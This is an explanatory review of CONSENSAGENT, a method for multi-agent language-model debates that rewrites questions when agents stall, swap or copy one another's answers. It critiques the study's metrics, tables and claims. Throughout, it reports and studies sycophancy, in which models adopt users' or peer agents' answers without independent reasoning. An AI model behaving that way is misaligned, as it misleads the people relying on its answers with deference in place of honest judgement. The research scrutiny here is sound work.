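# CONSENSAGENT: reducing sycophancy among language-model agents in multi-agent debate

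## What goes wrong when language models debate each other?

CONSENSAGENT is a procedure for running debates among language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In these debates, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This is meant to help them catch one another's mistakes, but Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) argue that the models often copy each other instead. They call this copying sycophancy, a word other researchers had used for chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users. When CONSENSAGENT detects copying or deadlock, another model rewrites the question and the debate continues. The three researchers, all at Virginia Tech, published the method in July 2025 in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are historical.

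### Debate and independent answers

Multi-agent debate in this form goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each participating model, or agent, first answers the question alone. The program running the debate then pastes the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. One such exchange is a round. Rounds continue up to a fixed limit or until consensus, the point at which all agents give the same answer, right or wrong. (AI safety researchers also use "debate" for a contest in which models argue before a judge who could not check the answers unaided, and Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, keeps the two apart. CONSENSAGENT belongs to the kind that only seeks a better joint answer.)

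The first results were encouraging. Du and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model debate for two rounds. Accuracy rose from 67% for a single agent to 82% on arithmetic, and from 77% to 85% on school mathematics problems. A majority vote among agents that never saw each other's answers reached 69% on arithmetic and 81% on the school problems. In some debates, every agent started with a wrong answer, but the group still reached the right one.

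Debate depends on the agents contributing independent judgments. Three agents that reach an answer separately supply three pieces of evidence for it, but if two of them copied the third, they supply only one. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measure this loss in *Who Convinced Whom?*. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same questions, three agents correct errors as well as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, which is three voters when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. On questions that the agents initially disagreed about, three small open models were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when agents reconsidered the same questions alone for as many rounds.

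Later work also found that most of the gain in accuracy comes from the independent first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72% accuracy, the best form of debate 74%, and a plain vote on the first answers 77%. They also modelled an idealised agent that adds its neighbours' answers to a running tally of its beliefs, and proved that a round of debate does not change the agent's expected belief in the right answer.

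Du and colleagues had noticed a possible cause of the problem. Their agents were "relatively 'agreeable'", and the researchers thought this might be because developers train chatbots on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn produced longer debates and better final answers.

### From pleasing users to copying agents

Researchers first found evidence of sycophancy in how models respond to users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants consistently shifted their answers towards the user's views across four kinds of writing task. They traced part of the cause to training data in which people compare two responses. People tend to prefer the response that matches their own views, and sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training on these comparisons rewards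 models for agreeing.

Pitre and colleagues reason that if training rewards a model for going along with a user's answer, the model may go along with any answer in its prompt, including one from another agent. They define sycophancy between agents as adopting another agent's answer without independent reasoning. In their example puzzle, Kristin and her son Justin visit Kristin's mother, Carol, and the agents must say how Carol is related to Justin. One agent correctly answers "grandmother" and the other answers "mother". Each then reads the other's answer and adopts it, so they still disagree, and the agent that was right is now wrong.

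The behaviour carries over to sources other than the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a claim supporting a wrong answer to exam questions for four recent models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic's Claude 5 family. The models followed such claims from users, and followed them more often when the prompt credited an expert or a reference work. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that it is seeking approval. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models generally give too much weight to claims in their prompts, including claims from users.

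In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models, which have had no training on human feedback, also switch towards their peers' answers, and that later training partly reduced this. Their results further weaken the training explanation. Pitre and colleagues therefore seem right to describe agents as sycophantic towards each other, but the cause they borrow from the research on users is probably not the main one. Agents also don't always give way. In Qian's debates on political and social opinion questions, among committees that included GPT-5.6 models, the agents ended on the option they had started with in over 90% of comparisons.

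### The preliminary study

Pitre and colleagues first measured how ordinary debates go. They paired two agents from the same model family that differed in size or training: GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B with Llama 3 70B, and two differently tuned versions of Mistral 7B. Each agent gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence score, then saw the other agent's response and could revise its own. A separate model judged whether the two answers matched, so that "4" and "four" would count as agreement. Debates stopped at consensus or after five rounds.

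The table gives the accuracy of a single agent, then of the debating pair, both in per cent. The figure in brackets is the sycophancy rate, the share of interactions that Pitre and colleagues counted as copying or swapping.

| Dataset | What it tests | GPT | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITAB | Listing books that meet set conditions | 63 → 57 (21) | 32 → 42 (43) | 25 → 36 (48) |
| CLUTRR | Inferring family relations from a story | 32 → 46 (42) | 26 → 30 (40) | 20 → 18 (39) |
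| HotpotQA | Combining facts from several passages | 34 → 47 (30) | 33 → 28 (36) | 31 → 43 (41) |
| Ethics | Judging whether an act is acceptable | 73 → 77 (29) | 51 → 60 (29) | 37 → 22 (39) |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 50 → 80 (32) | 68 → 78 (38) | 51 → 60 (34) |
| TriviaQA | Trivia with a supporting text | 35 → 48 (32) | 29 → 20 (39) | 20 → 30 (37) |

Debate helped in 13 of the 18 model-dataset pairings and hurt in five, with the largest drop for Mistral on Ethics. The largest gain, 30 points for GPT on GSM8K, is somewhat suspect because *CONSENSAGENT* reports 92% for GPT-4o alone on that dataset in its main experiments. Debate also increased the time per question in every pairing, by a factor of about 1.6 to almost 12. For GPT, the time roughly tripled on average.

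The sycophancy rates are high, ranging from 21% to 42% for GPT, 29% to 43% for Llama and 34% to 48% for Mistral, but they are no higher on average where debate lowered accuracy. The rate averages 35% in the five model-dataset pairings where accuracy fell and 37% in the thirteen where it rose. GPT had its lowest rate on KITAB, the only dataset where debate lowered its accuracy.

Pitre and colleagues used only two agents for simplicity and expected the problem to get worse with more. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, found the opposite going from two agents to three. They looked at debates where the agents disagreed at first and at least one had the right answer. On a hard exam benchmark, 63% of these debates failed to end with the agents agreeing on the right answer when there were two copies of Qwen3-32B, compared with 32% when there were three.

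### What counts as copying

To compute the rate, Pitre and colleagues excluded the questions that the agents settled without a debate and looked for two patterns in the rest. In most of the cases they found, the agents agreed on a wrong answer within one or two rounds, and the agent that switched gave an explanation almost identical to the other's. The remaining 10–15% were cyclic swaps like the one between "grandmother" and "mother".

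"Almost identical" means a cosine similarity above 0.95. To calculate this, a program turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (a · b)/(|a||b|). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pitre and colleagues do not name the method that produced their vectors, and some methods give high scores to almost any two passages on the same topic. They also do not report how similar two agents' explanations are when the agents reach the same answer independently, and on a short family puzzle those explanations could be very similar.

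A more basic problem with using similarity to measure sycophancy is that an agent that checks a peer's argument, finds it convincing and repeats it will match the peer's explanation as closely as one that copies without checking. Counting only wrong agreements excludes cases where the argument was good, but an agent can still weigh a plausible bad argument and be persuaded by it, which is an error of judgement rather than deference. This restriction also excludes copying that led to a right answer, so readers cannot tell from the rate whether copying does more harm than good.

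Experiments with better controls suggest that agents sometimes copy their peers and sometimes change their answers without peer influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o, one of the models in the preliminary study, on exam questions where the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing their peers' answers, agents changed their own in 37% of cases, so some of the swaps that Pitre and colleagues counted may not have been caused by peers. Agents that kept their answers were then shown their peers' answers without any reasoning, and 29% of the time they switched to one of them. This supports the claim that agents copy each other even without an argument to persuade them. Of those 960 switches, though, 349 turned a wrong answer into a right one, 295 did the reverse, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another.

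Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of the answer changes, depending on the model, the agents already gave their new answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% when agents changed their minds alone. An explanation written after the answer is settled is weak evidence of independent thought, so this result favours Pitre and colleagues. But a peer's argument can still be the reason an agent settles on a new answer before writing anything. When Batra and colleagues showed agents either their peers' answers alone or their peers' reasoning with the final answers removed, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence on one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

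Pitre and colleagues offer further evidence that the agreement they saw was not genuine. In over 20% of the debates that ended wrong, the correct answer had come up during the discussion and the agents had dropped it. Debate should prevent this, but a persuasive mistake or a spontaneous change of answer could produce it as well as copying could. Stopping agents from copying each other could directly recover these debates at most, because in the rest of the failed debates, up to four-fifths of them, neither agent ever produced the right answer.

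### Does sycophancy make debates longer?

In most of the sycophancy cases that Pitre and colleagues report, the agents quickly agree on a wrong answer, ending the debate in the first or second of five possible rounds. These cases count against their claim that sycophancy adds computation as well as errors by forcing agents through extra rounds before they agree. Debates run longer only in the other 10–15% of cases, where the agents swap answers and so still disagree. Yao and colleagues likewise describe the danger of sycophancy between agents as premature consensus. Batra and colleagues ran twelve-round debates in which 94–99% of the groups that began divided ended unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose members reconsidered alone.

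The preliminary results weakly support the claim. Across the 18 pairings, those with higher sycophancy rates also tended to need more rounds, with a correlation of about 0.44. Much of that correlation comes from two Mistral pairings, on KITAB and HotpotQA. A correlation this weak across so few points could easily have another explanation, such as harder questions increasing both sycophancy and the number of rounds.

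CONSENSAGENT proposes unclear questions as another possible cause. It attributes 50% of the failures reviewed by hand to agents misunderstanding the prompt, 40% to ambiguous instructions and 10% to differences in how the agents formatted their answers. In one TriviaQA debate about the rapper married to Beyoncé, the agents gave different names for the same man. The CLUTRR puzzles ask how two people are related without specifying the direction of the relationship. Such disagreements can last any number of rounds because each agent may be correctly answering its own interpretation of the question. The three shares add up to 100%, leaving none for copying or ignorance, so they probably describe only failures already traced to the prompt. Still, this finding shaped the remedy more than the sycophancy rate did. The method uses copying as one sign that a debate is going wrong, and it responds by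 clarifying the question.

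## How does CONSENSAGENT work?

CONSENSAGENT adds two steps to an ordinary debate. It rewrites the question when the debate goes wrong, and it uses a formula to choose the answer if the agents still disagree at the end. Pitre and colleagues divide the process into four phases: answering, debating, rewriting and choosing.

### Answering and debating

The first two phases work much as they did in the preliminary study. In Phase 1, each agent answers alone, giving an explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The agents can be different models or versions of the same model. The main experiments used groups of three and five agents.

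If the answers differ, Phase 2 begins. The prompt invites each agent to revise its response and asks it to explain what it agrees and disagrees with. The debate lasts up to five rounds, and the program running it records every answer.

The prompt for Phase 2 doesn't ask for a new confidence score. In the one debate that Pitre and colleagues print in full, scores appear only beside the first answers. An agent that changes its answer may therefore keep the score from its earlier one, which causes a problem in Phase 4.

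### What interrupts a debate

Three rules, or triggers, can interrupt the debate:

- The stall trigger fires when a majority of agents keep their answers from one round to the next without reaching consensus.
- The swap trigger fires when a majority exchange answers, as the two agents did with "grandmother" and "mother".
- The copy trigger fires when agents adopt an answer that another agent gave in the previous round and the cosine similarity of the explanations is above 0.80.

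In small groups, users can set the triggers to fire when a single agent behaves this way. (Pitre and colleagues number the triggers t0 to t2 when they define them, but t1 to t3 when they report how often they fired.)

A trigger can fire even after the agents have reached consensus. Otherwise, the copy trigger would be of little use, because copying usually produces agreement.

Pitre and colleagues don't explain why they use a threshold of 0.80 here, when they used a stricter 0.95 to count sycophancy in their preliminary study. The lower threshold catches more copying in which the agent has reworded the explanation, but it also catches more agents that were genuinely persuaded. Yao and colleagues object that the method treats sycophancy purely as a fault, although agents sometimes need to adopt a correct answer from a peer. The program can't distinguish that from sycophancy because it doesn't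 have the correct answer, so a false alarm can reopen a debate that had ended correctly.

The stall trigger has a similar weakness. Pitre and colleagues describe a stalled debate as one in which the agents don't engage with each other's answers or explanations, but the rule only checks whether the answers change. Suppose two of three agents have the right answer, point out an arithmetic mistake in the third's working, and keep their answer. The trigger fires even though they engaged with the third agent's explanation. When three agents finish a round without consensus, the trigger fires unless at least two of them have changed their answers.

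### How the prompt optimiser learns

The prompt optimiser, which rewrites the question, is a version of GPT-4o that Pitre and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on examples that each pair an original question with an improved version.

To create these pairs, Pitre and colleagues had Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o agents debate 150 questions from each dataset, separate from the test questions. An ordinary GPT-4o then read each debate together with the correct answer and named three faults in the question. The researchers call these faults "gradients". In machine learning, a gradient is usually a list of numbers showing how a model's error changes with each of its parameters, but here the gradients are written comments, which GPT-4o uses to write three new versions of the question.

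For this step, Pitre and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to reframe the question completely, add guiding steps and important information, remove irrelevant details, and make sure the new prompt leads to the correct answer. They tried each version three times on each of three models and kept the one with the highest accuracy over the nine attempts. Of the 150 resulting pairs, they used the 100 with the best results for fine-tuning.

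This procedure favours any wording that gets agents to the right answer. An easy way to do that is to include most of the solution in the rewrite, and the selection doesn't penalise this. Yet Pitre and colleagues don't want the optimiser to answer the questions itself, because that would make it a single point of failure and make the debate pointless.

The fine-tuned optimiser also learns from examples that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct answer, so GPT-4o could write steps that led to it. The optimiser learns to write the same kind of steps but isn't given the answer. When it adds guidance of its own, it has to work out the solution first and can get it wrong.

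### What the optimiser sees during a debate

When a trigger fires, the optimiser receives only the original question, without the agents' answers or explanations or any indication of which trigger fired. It rewrites the question using patterns it learned in training, so the debate affects only when the question is rewritten.

This is easy to miss because Pitre and colleagues' abstract describes the method as refining prompts "based on agent interactions", and Pitre's master's thesis, *Toward Deliberative AI* (2025), describes it similarly. Both descriptions are accurate for the training stage, when GPT-4o did read the debates. The published pseudocode adds to the confusion by listing the agents' discussions as an input throughout and running the fine-tuned optimiser only "if ground truth is available". That condition must be a mistake, because fine-tuning was meant to let the optimiser work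 without the correct answer.

Pitre and colleagues first included the debates in the fine-tuning data, but training became less stable and accuracy fell. They argue that the optimiser doesn't need the debates because agents make similar mistakes on questions from the same dataset. That is plausible for CLUTRR, the family puzzles, where many questions leave out the direction of the relationship. It is less convincing when the confusion is specific to one question. If two agents interpret an ambiguous sentence differently, the optimiser has to infer which sentence it was without the debate.

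This also means the optimiser can rewrite a question before any debate. Pitre and colleagues suggest that users short of time or money could send their question straight to it.

### Choosing the team's answer

Many debate systems use a judge, another model that picks an answer if the agents haven't agreed by the last round. Pitre and colleagues object that this makes the result depend on one model, and assumes that it can answer a question on which several others have failed. In Phase 4, CONSENSAGENT instead groups the agents by their answers and gives each group a score:

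score = mean confidence × log(1 + n) × (1 + S)

Here n is the number of agents, and S is the consistency score, which is higher for answers that agents have held since the start. CONSENSAGENT picks the answer with the highest score.

Suppose two agents answer "father" with confidence 0.8 and 0.6, a third answers "uncle" with confidence 0.9, and S is 0 for both answers. Using natural logarithms, "father" scores 0.7 × ln 3 = 0.769 and "uncle" scores 0.9 × ln 2 = 0.624. The pair wins although its average confidence is lower. (Another base for the logarithm would multiply every score by the same amount and leave the winner unchanged.)

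The logarithm makes each additional agent add less weight than the one before. A group of five gets about 2.6 times the weight of a single agent, compared with five times in a simple vote. This discount makes sense if some of the five copied the others, but the formula applies the same discount to agents that agreed independently.

The consistency score, S, can reverse the result. Suppose the third agent has answered "uncle" from the beginning. If S is 0.5 for "uncle" and still 0 for "father", the overall score for "uncle" rises to 0.936 and it wins. Any S above about 0.23 for "uncle" would be enough. Pitre and colleagues don't give a formula or range for S, or a rule for scoring an answer that one agent held all along and another adopted later.

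The formula also conflicts with the stall trigger. An agent that keeps its answer helps set off the trigger in Phase 2, but the formula gives that answer a bonus in Phase 4. And if the confidence scores do all come from Phase 1, an agent that first answered "uncle" with confidence 0.8 and then switched to "father" would add its 0.8 confidence in "uncle" to the score for "father".

### The Dave Brubeck debate

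In the debate that Pitre and colleagues print in full, the agents have to say when a company was founded. The jazz pianist Dave Brubeck and his quartet recorded the live album *Park Avenue South* at the company's Manhattan branch. An agent has to identify the company and then find its founding year, which Pitre and colleagues list as 1887. The question comes from the dataset that Yang, Qi and colleagues built from Wikipedia and introduced in *HotpotQA*.

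The first agent answers 1887, the founding year it gives for Columbia Records, with confidence 0.92. The second answers "Columbia Records" with confidence 0.8. The third answers 1920 with confidence 0.4, giving that as the year Brubeck performed in Manhattan, though it is the year he was born. After reading each other's responses, all three keep their answers, and the second argues that the others have misread the question. This sets off the stall trigger. CONSENSAGENT then rewrites the question to instruct the agents to identify the company first, then give the year it was founded as a single number. In the next round, all three answer 1887.

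The rewrite cleared up a misunderstanding, since the second agent had named a company when the question asked for a year. But the agents then agreed on the wrong company. East Carolina University's library catalogue places the recording at a Starbucks on 29th Street and Park Avenue South in July 2002. Starbucks was founded in 1971, so the answer that Pitre and colleagues list as correct is wrong too. None of the agents had mentioned Starbucks, and the clearer question didn't lead them to it.

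This consensus also looks a lot like copying. The second and third agents switched to the first agent's answer and gave almost the same explanation, that Brubeck recorded in Manhattan for Columbia Records and that the company dates from 1887. Pitre and colleagues don't report how similar these explanations were. If the similarity was above 0.80, which seems likely, the copy trigger should have fired in the debate they present as resolved.

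CONSENSAGENT also didn't need the rewrite to arrive at 1887. If no agent had changed its answer, the formula would have compared three answers, each held by one agent from the start. The first agent's answer, 1887, would have won because that agent had the highest confidence.

### What the rewrites add

On average, the optimiser turns a prompt of about 30 words into one of about 100. The published examples vary in how much work they leave for the agents. Four of them are summarised here:

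| Dataset | Original question | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Who is the rapper married to Beyoncé? | Asks for his stage name, in one word |
| KITAB | Which books have titles that start with "c"? | Includes titles where an article comes before the "c" word |
| CLUTRR | How are Johanna and Henry, two people in a short story, related? | Names Wayne as Johanna's husband and Henry as Wayne's father, then asks what Henry is to Johanna |
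| Ethics | Is it ethical to give a debater you like sympathetic judges? | Asks whether favouritism undermines debate, and where support becomes manipulation |

The TriviaQA rewrite only specifies the form of the answer. The KITAB rewrite adds what looks like a rule for marking the answers, which an agent could hardly have guessed from the question. The CLUTRR rewrite solves most of the puzzle. The original story describes Matthew as the son of Wayne and the son of Johanna but never mentions a marriage between them, and connecting them through him is the main step in the reasoning. The optimiser makes that connection, so the agents only need to know the word "father-in-law". In the Ethics example, the added questions point strongly towards "unethical".

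The rewrite for GSM8K, the school arithmetic dataset, gives nearly the whole solution but contains a mistake. In the problem, Colby has $150 a month to spend at the cinema. Tickets cost $10 on Fridays and Saturdays and $7 on other days, popcorn costs $8 and a box of candy costs $2. This month he has seen five films at $10 and eight at $7, and has bought two tubs of popcorn and four boxes of candy. It is the last day of the month, a Friday, and he wants popcorn and candy tonight. The task is to work out how many films he can see.

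So far he has spent 50 + 56 + 16 + 8 = $130, which leaves $20. Tonight's popcorn and candy cost $10, and the remaining $10 buys one ticket. The answer is therefore 1, which matches the answer to the same question in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

The rewrite has the agents do the same sums until $20 is left. It then instructs them to subtract the price of a Friday ticket, the popcorn and the candy, and divide the remainder by $10 to find how many more Friday tickets Colby can afford. The result is 0 because no money remains. The optimiser's rewrite treats tonight's film as already paid for and calculates how many others he can see.

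Agents that follow these steps correctly will all give the same wrong answer. Their mistakes would not be independent, because they would all come from the same prompt. Pitre and colleagues object to using a judge because it makes the group depend on one model, but their optimiser does the same. They present this rewrite as a successful clarification, and don't say whether it comes from the training stage, where GPT-4o had the correct answer, or from the finished optimiser.

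The published rewrites for KITAB, HotpotQA and TriviaQA also tell agents not to agree with each other without reason. (The HotpotQA example is a different version of the Brubeck question from the one in the printed debate, which lacks this instruction.) The instruction targets sycophancy directly without making the question clearer. Since more stubborn agents did better in Du and colleagues' debates, the instruction could account for some of any benefit from rewriting. Testing this would require a debate that uses the original question with only this instruction added.

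## Did it improve accuracy, cost and independence?

Pitre and colleagues tested the full method on 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the six datasets, running each question three times and averaging the results. For comparison, they had single models answer directly, answer after seeing five worked examples, or combine self-refinement with self-consistency. In this combination, a model criticises and improves its answer, writes several versions and picks the most consistent one. They also ran standard debates with three or five agents, some with a judge, and a rival method called ReConcile.

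### Accuracy

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) has different models discuss a question for up to three rounds and then vote, with more weight for more confident agents. The agents also see "convincing samples", a few questions with human explanations that led another agent to correct a wrong answer. CONSENSAGENT follows much the same outline and adds the triggers, the rewriting and the consistency score, so ReConcile is its closest competitor. One advantage of ReConcile's design is that agents give a new confidence score in every round, so the vote doesn't rely on outdated scores.

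The table gives accuracy in per cent. Pitre and colleagues tested two teams that mixed different models, and the CONSENSAGENT column shows the better team's score on each dataset. The two teams' scores never differ by more than 2 points. The last column shows GPT-4o's best result without other agents.

| Dataset | CONSENSAGENT, mixed models | ReConcile | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITAB | 82 | 66 | 63 |
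| CLUTRR | 62 | 49 | 50 |
| HotpotQA | 61 | 56 | 64 |
| Ethics | 78 | 72 | 71 |
| GSM8K | 96 | 93 | 94 |
| TriviaQA | 77 | 65 | 59 |

CONSENSAGENT beat ReConcile on every dataset, by an average of 9 points. Pitre and colleagues also claim "state-of-the-art results across all benchmark datasets" in their abstract, but their own figures contradict this. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o alone scored 64% with self-refinement and self-consistency, and 63% with five worked examples. On Ethics, three GPT agents debating in front of a judge scored 77%, only one point below CONSENSAGENT.

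Teams from a single model family also usually did better with CONSENSAGENT than in standard debates of the same size and family, improving in 16 of 18 cases and tying in one. In the remaining case, three GPT agents on TriviaQA scored 55% with CONSENSAGENT and 60% in a standard debate with a judge. Five GPT agents in a standard debate scored 64%, and a single GPT-4o answering directly scored 57%.

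These comparisons are valid only within the main experiment. GPT-4o alone scores 92% on GSM8K there, but 50% in the preliminary study. The single-agent scores for Llama and Mistral are the same in both, so only the GPT scores changed. Pitre and colleagues don't explain why. The 50% might belong to the smaller GPT-4o mini, but a weaker model wouldn't explain why the preliminary GPT scores on KITAB and Ethics are higher than the later ones.

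### How much could be chance?

Chance can change a score on a 100-question test considerably. If a method's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the score has a standard error (a typical chance deviation) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 100, that is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. Averaging three runs lowers this error slightly by reducing the effect of randomness in the models' answers, but the 100 questions may still happen to suit one method.

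When two methods both score near 60%, the standard error of the gap between them is about 7 points, so the gap has to reach about 14 points to clear the usual 95% threshold. This calculation treats the two scores as independent. A paired comparison, which compares the methods question by question, is usually more precise, but Pitre and colleagues don't report the per-question results or any error bars. The true uncertainty may also be a little larger than the formula implies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

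By this standard, only the 16-point lead over ReConcile on KITAB is clear on its own. The leads on CLUTRR and TriviaQA come close, and those of 3 to 6 points on the other datasets are weak evidence. The leads are more convincing together, because their average of 9 points has a standard error of about 2.5 and is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also used 100 questions per dataset and at least three runs, but they reported standard deviations and repeated two of their tests on the full datasets.

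### Rounds and costs

About 90% of debates using CONSENSAGENT reached consensus within three rounds, compared with under 70% of standard debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the method lowers overall cost.

Their averages don't support this. For a team of GPT-4o, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they list the rounds before a trigger fired and the rounds after it. Adding the two gives more rounds than standard debate on five of the six datasets. On GSM8K, for example, the total is 2.00 + 0.83 = 2.83 rounds, against 2.37 for standard debate. Only KITAB debates became shorter, at 3.52 rounds against 3.78. Across all six datasets, the average rises from about 2.8 rounds to 3.1. (This assumes that the two columns can be added, as Pitre and colleagues do themselves when they describe a typical debate as two rounds before the rewrite and one after.)

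The consensus figures and the averages could both be right if CONSENSAGENT shortens the longest debates and lengthens the shortest. The copy trigger should lengthen short debates, because it can reopen one that ended in quick agreement. The extra round might be worthwhile, since agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) ran debates on 100 exam questions and found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.20 between reaching consensus and being right.

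The cost in money is small but also seems to go up. Pitre and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o uses 300 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for the initial response, 1,500 for the debate and 1,000 for the stage after the rewrite. If these are separate stages, a question costs 2.25 cents without a rewrite and 3.5 cents with one. The difference would be smaller if the standard debate ran longer than one interrupted by a trigger.

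Fine-tuning the optimiser cost less than $2 per dataset and usually took 10 to 15 minutes. That price probably covers only the training run, not the debates and 4,050 trial answers per dataset (150 questions × 3 rewrites × 9 attempts) used to produce the training pairs. Anyone adapting the method to a new kind of question would also need 150 examples with known answers, which could be a bigger obstacle than the price.

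### Did the agents copy each other less?

Pitre and colleagues report that sycophancy fell by 7–30% after the question was rewritten, with some reduction on every dataset. They don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or proportions of the original rate. GPT's rate on CLUTRR in the preliminary study was 42%, so a 30% fall would leave 12% if the figures are percentage points, or 29% if they are proportions.

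The researchers attribute part of the fall in sycophancy to shorter debates, because agents that agree soon after the rewrite have fewer chances to copy. They suspect the triggers and the rewriting also help directly, but didn't measure these effects separately.

The rate could also fall without the agents becoming more independent. It mostly counts quick agreements on a wrong answer, so it drops if rewriting the question leads more agents to the right answer, even if they copy each other as readily as before. A better test would show agents the same wrong answer from a peer, once with the original question and once with the rewritten one, and compare how often they switch to it.

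The two sycophancy triggers fired in 15–40% of cases, and the stall trigger in 3–7%. This shows that agents often adopt each other's answers. Pitre and colleagues see it as evidence that sycophancy is common, but some of those agents may have had good reason to change their answers.

### What produced the gains?

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Pitre and colleagues removed them one at a time from a mixed team. The results are again in per cent:

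| Dataset | Full method | No rewriting | No final scoring | No confidence scores | No consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITAB | 80 | 63 | 72 | 74 | 76 |
| CLUTRR | 62 | 42 | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| HotpotQA | 60 | 54 | 50 | 54 | 53 |
| Ethics | 78 | 70 | 66 | 70 | 70 |
| GSM8K | 96 | 88 | 91 | 91 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | 77 | 43 | 71 | 69 | 72 |

Removing the rewriting lowered accuracy by about 16 points on average, and removing the final scoring phase lowered it by about 8. Pitre and colleagues state that removing the rewriting consistently did the most damage, but on HotpotQA and Ethics, removing the final scoring lowered accuracy by 4 points more, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

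The size of the scoring effect is harder to explain. The formula only matters when agents still disagree when the debate ends, and about 90% of debates reach consensus within three rounds. Removing it should change at most about a tenth of the answers, yet accuracy on Ethics fell by 12 points. Either Ethics had unusually many unresolved debates or part of the drop is random variation.

TriviaQA accounts for more than a third of the total effect of rewriting, and that result looks odd too. Without rewriting, the team scored 43%, well below the 57% GPT-4o scored alone and the 65% ReConcile scored, also without rewriting. So the 34-point difference may be due as much to how badly the debate went without rewriting as to the quality of the rewrites. If the trigger frequencies are shares of all questions, the optimiser rewrote at most 47% of them. To produce the 34-point difference, it would have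 had to turn at least 72% of those from wrong to right, after subtracting any it turned from right to wrong.

Still, rewriting probably helped, and a further experiment suggests that training the optimiser was part of the reason. Pitre and colleagues compared their optimiser with two untrained alternatives on a dataset they don't name. One was a model told only to make the question more specific and less ambiguous. The other also read the agents' debate. With Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o agents respectively, the trained optimiser gave accuracies of 53%, 49% and 55%, compared with 30%, 33% and 38% for the first alternative and 32%, 39% and 38% for the second.

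Reading the debate therefore added little, and nothing for GPT-4o. This counts against the idea that debates reveal misunderstandings that a model can then fix by rewording the question. The improvement came from training on rewrites that GPT-4o had written while it could see the correct answers.

The optimiser probably learned, among other things, how each dataset is marked. Pitre and colleagues write that its KITAB rewrites specify what agents should include and exclude, and cover common mistakes it had seen in the dataset's answer key. CONSENSAGENT also has its largest lead over ReConcile on KITAB. An agent given the marking rules will score higher without reasoning any better or more independently. The single models CONSENSAGENT was compared with were given at most five worked examples.

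Pitre and colleagues trained a generic optimiser on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and GSM8K together and report a gain of about 7% over the strongest baseline on HotpotQA. Because HotpotQA was part of the training data, this result doesn't test whether the optimiser can handle new kinds of question, which would make it more useful. The gain is also measured against a Llama 3 baseline, not against GPT-4o, which reached 64% alone.

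### The missing control

None of the reported experiments tests the rewritten question on a single agent, or on several agents that answer separately and vote, since every version in the table above includes a debate. If one agent did as well with the rewritten question as the full team, the improvement would come from the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rewriting and have little to do with reduced sycophancy. The vote matters as a control because Choi and colleagues found that voting on independent answers accounts for most of the gain usually seen from debate.

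This test would have taken little extra work, since the training procedure already tried each rewrite on single models. Pitre and colleagues write that going straight to the optimiser produces high-quality consensus, but they give no accuracy figures for it. Elsewhere they argue for keeping the debate because agents sometimes needed two or three rounds to agree after a rewrite, but needing more rounds doesn't show that the extra discussion improved the answers.

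In the published results, CONSENSAGENT raised accuracy over standard debates of the same size and model family by an average of 5 points for GPT agents, 7.5 for Llama and 13.5 for Mistral. The larger gains for weaker models are some indirect evidence that the optimiser, itself a GPT-4o model, solves part of the problem for them, but weaker models may also simply have more room to improve.

On the other hand, mixed teams did much better than teams of three GPT agents when both had the same optimiser. On TriviaQA, mixed teams scored 77% and GPT teams 55%, although all-Llama and all-Mistral teams scored only 40% and 24%. Rewriting the questions doesn't obviously explain this by itself, so the mix of models seems to help, but it might do so without any useful debate. Different models make different mistakes, which a vote could correct. They also disagree more often at the start, so more of their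 questions go to debate, where a trigger can send the questions to the optimiser. Giving a mixed team the rewritten questions and taking a vote without debate would separate these possibilities.

### Limitations and replication

Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit open-ended or creative tasks, because the optimiser assumes each question has one correct answer. They expect less benefit when the agents are too similar. They also list the added expense of training the optimiser and its dependence on particular datasets as limitations. They leave the root cause of sycophancy to future work, which they suggest may need to examine how developers train the models.

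As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of CONSENSAGENT, used it as a baseline in a later study, or tested it on newer models, so the evidence for it still comes from one set of experiments by its developers.

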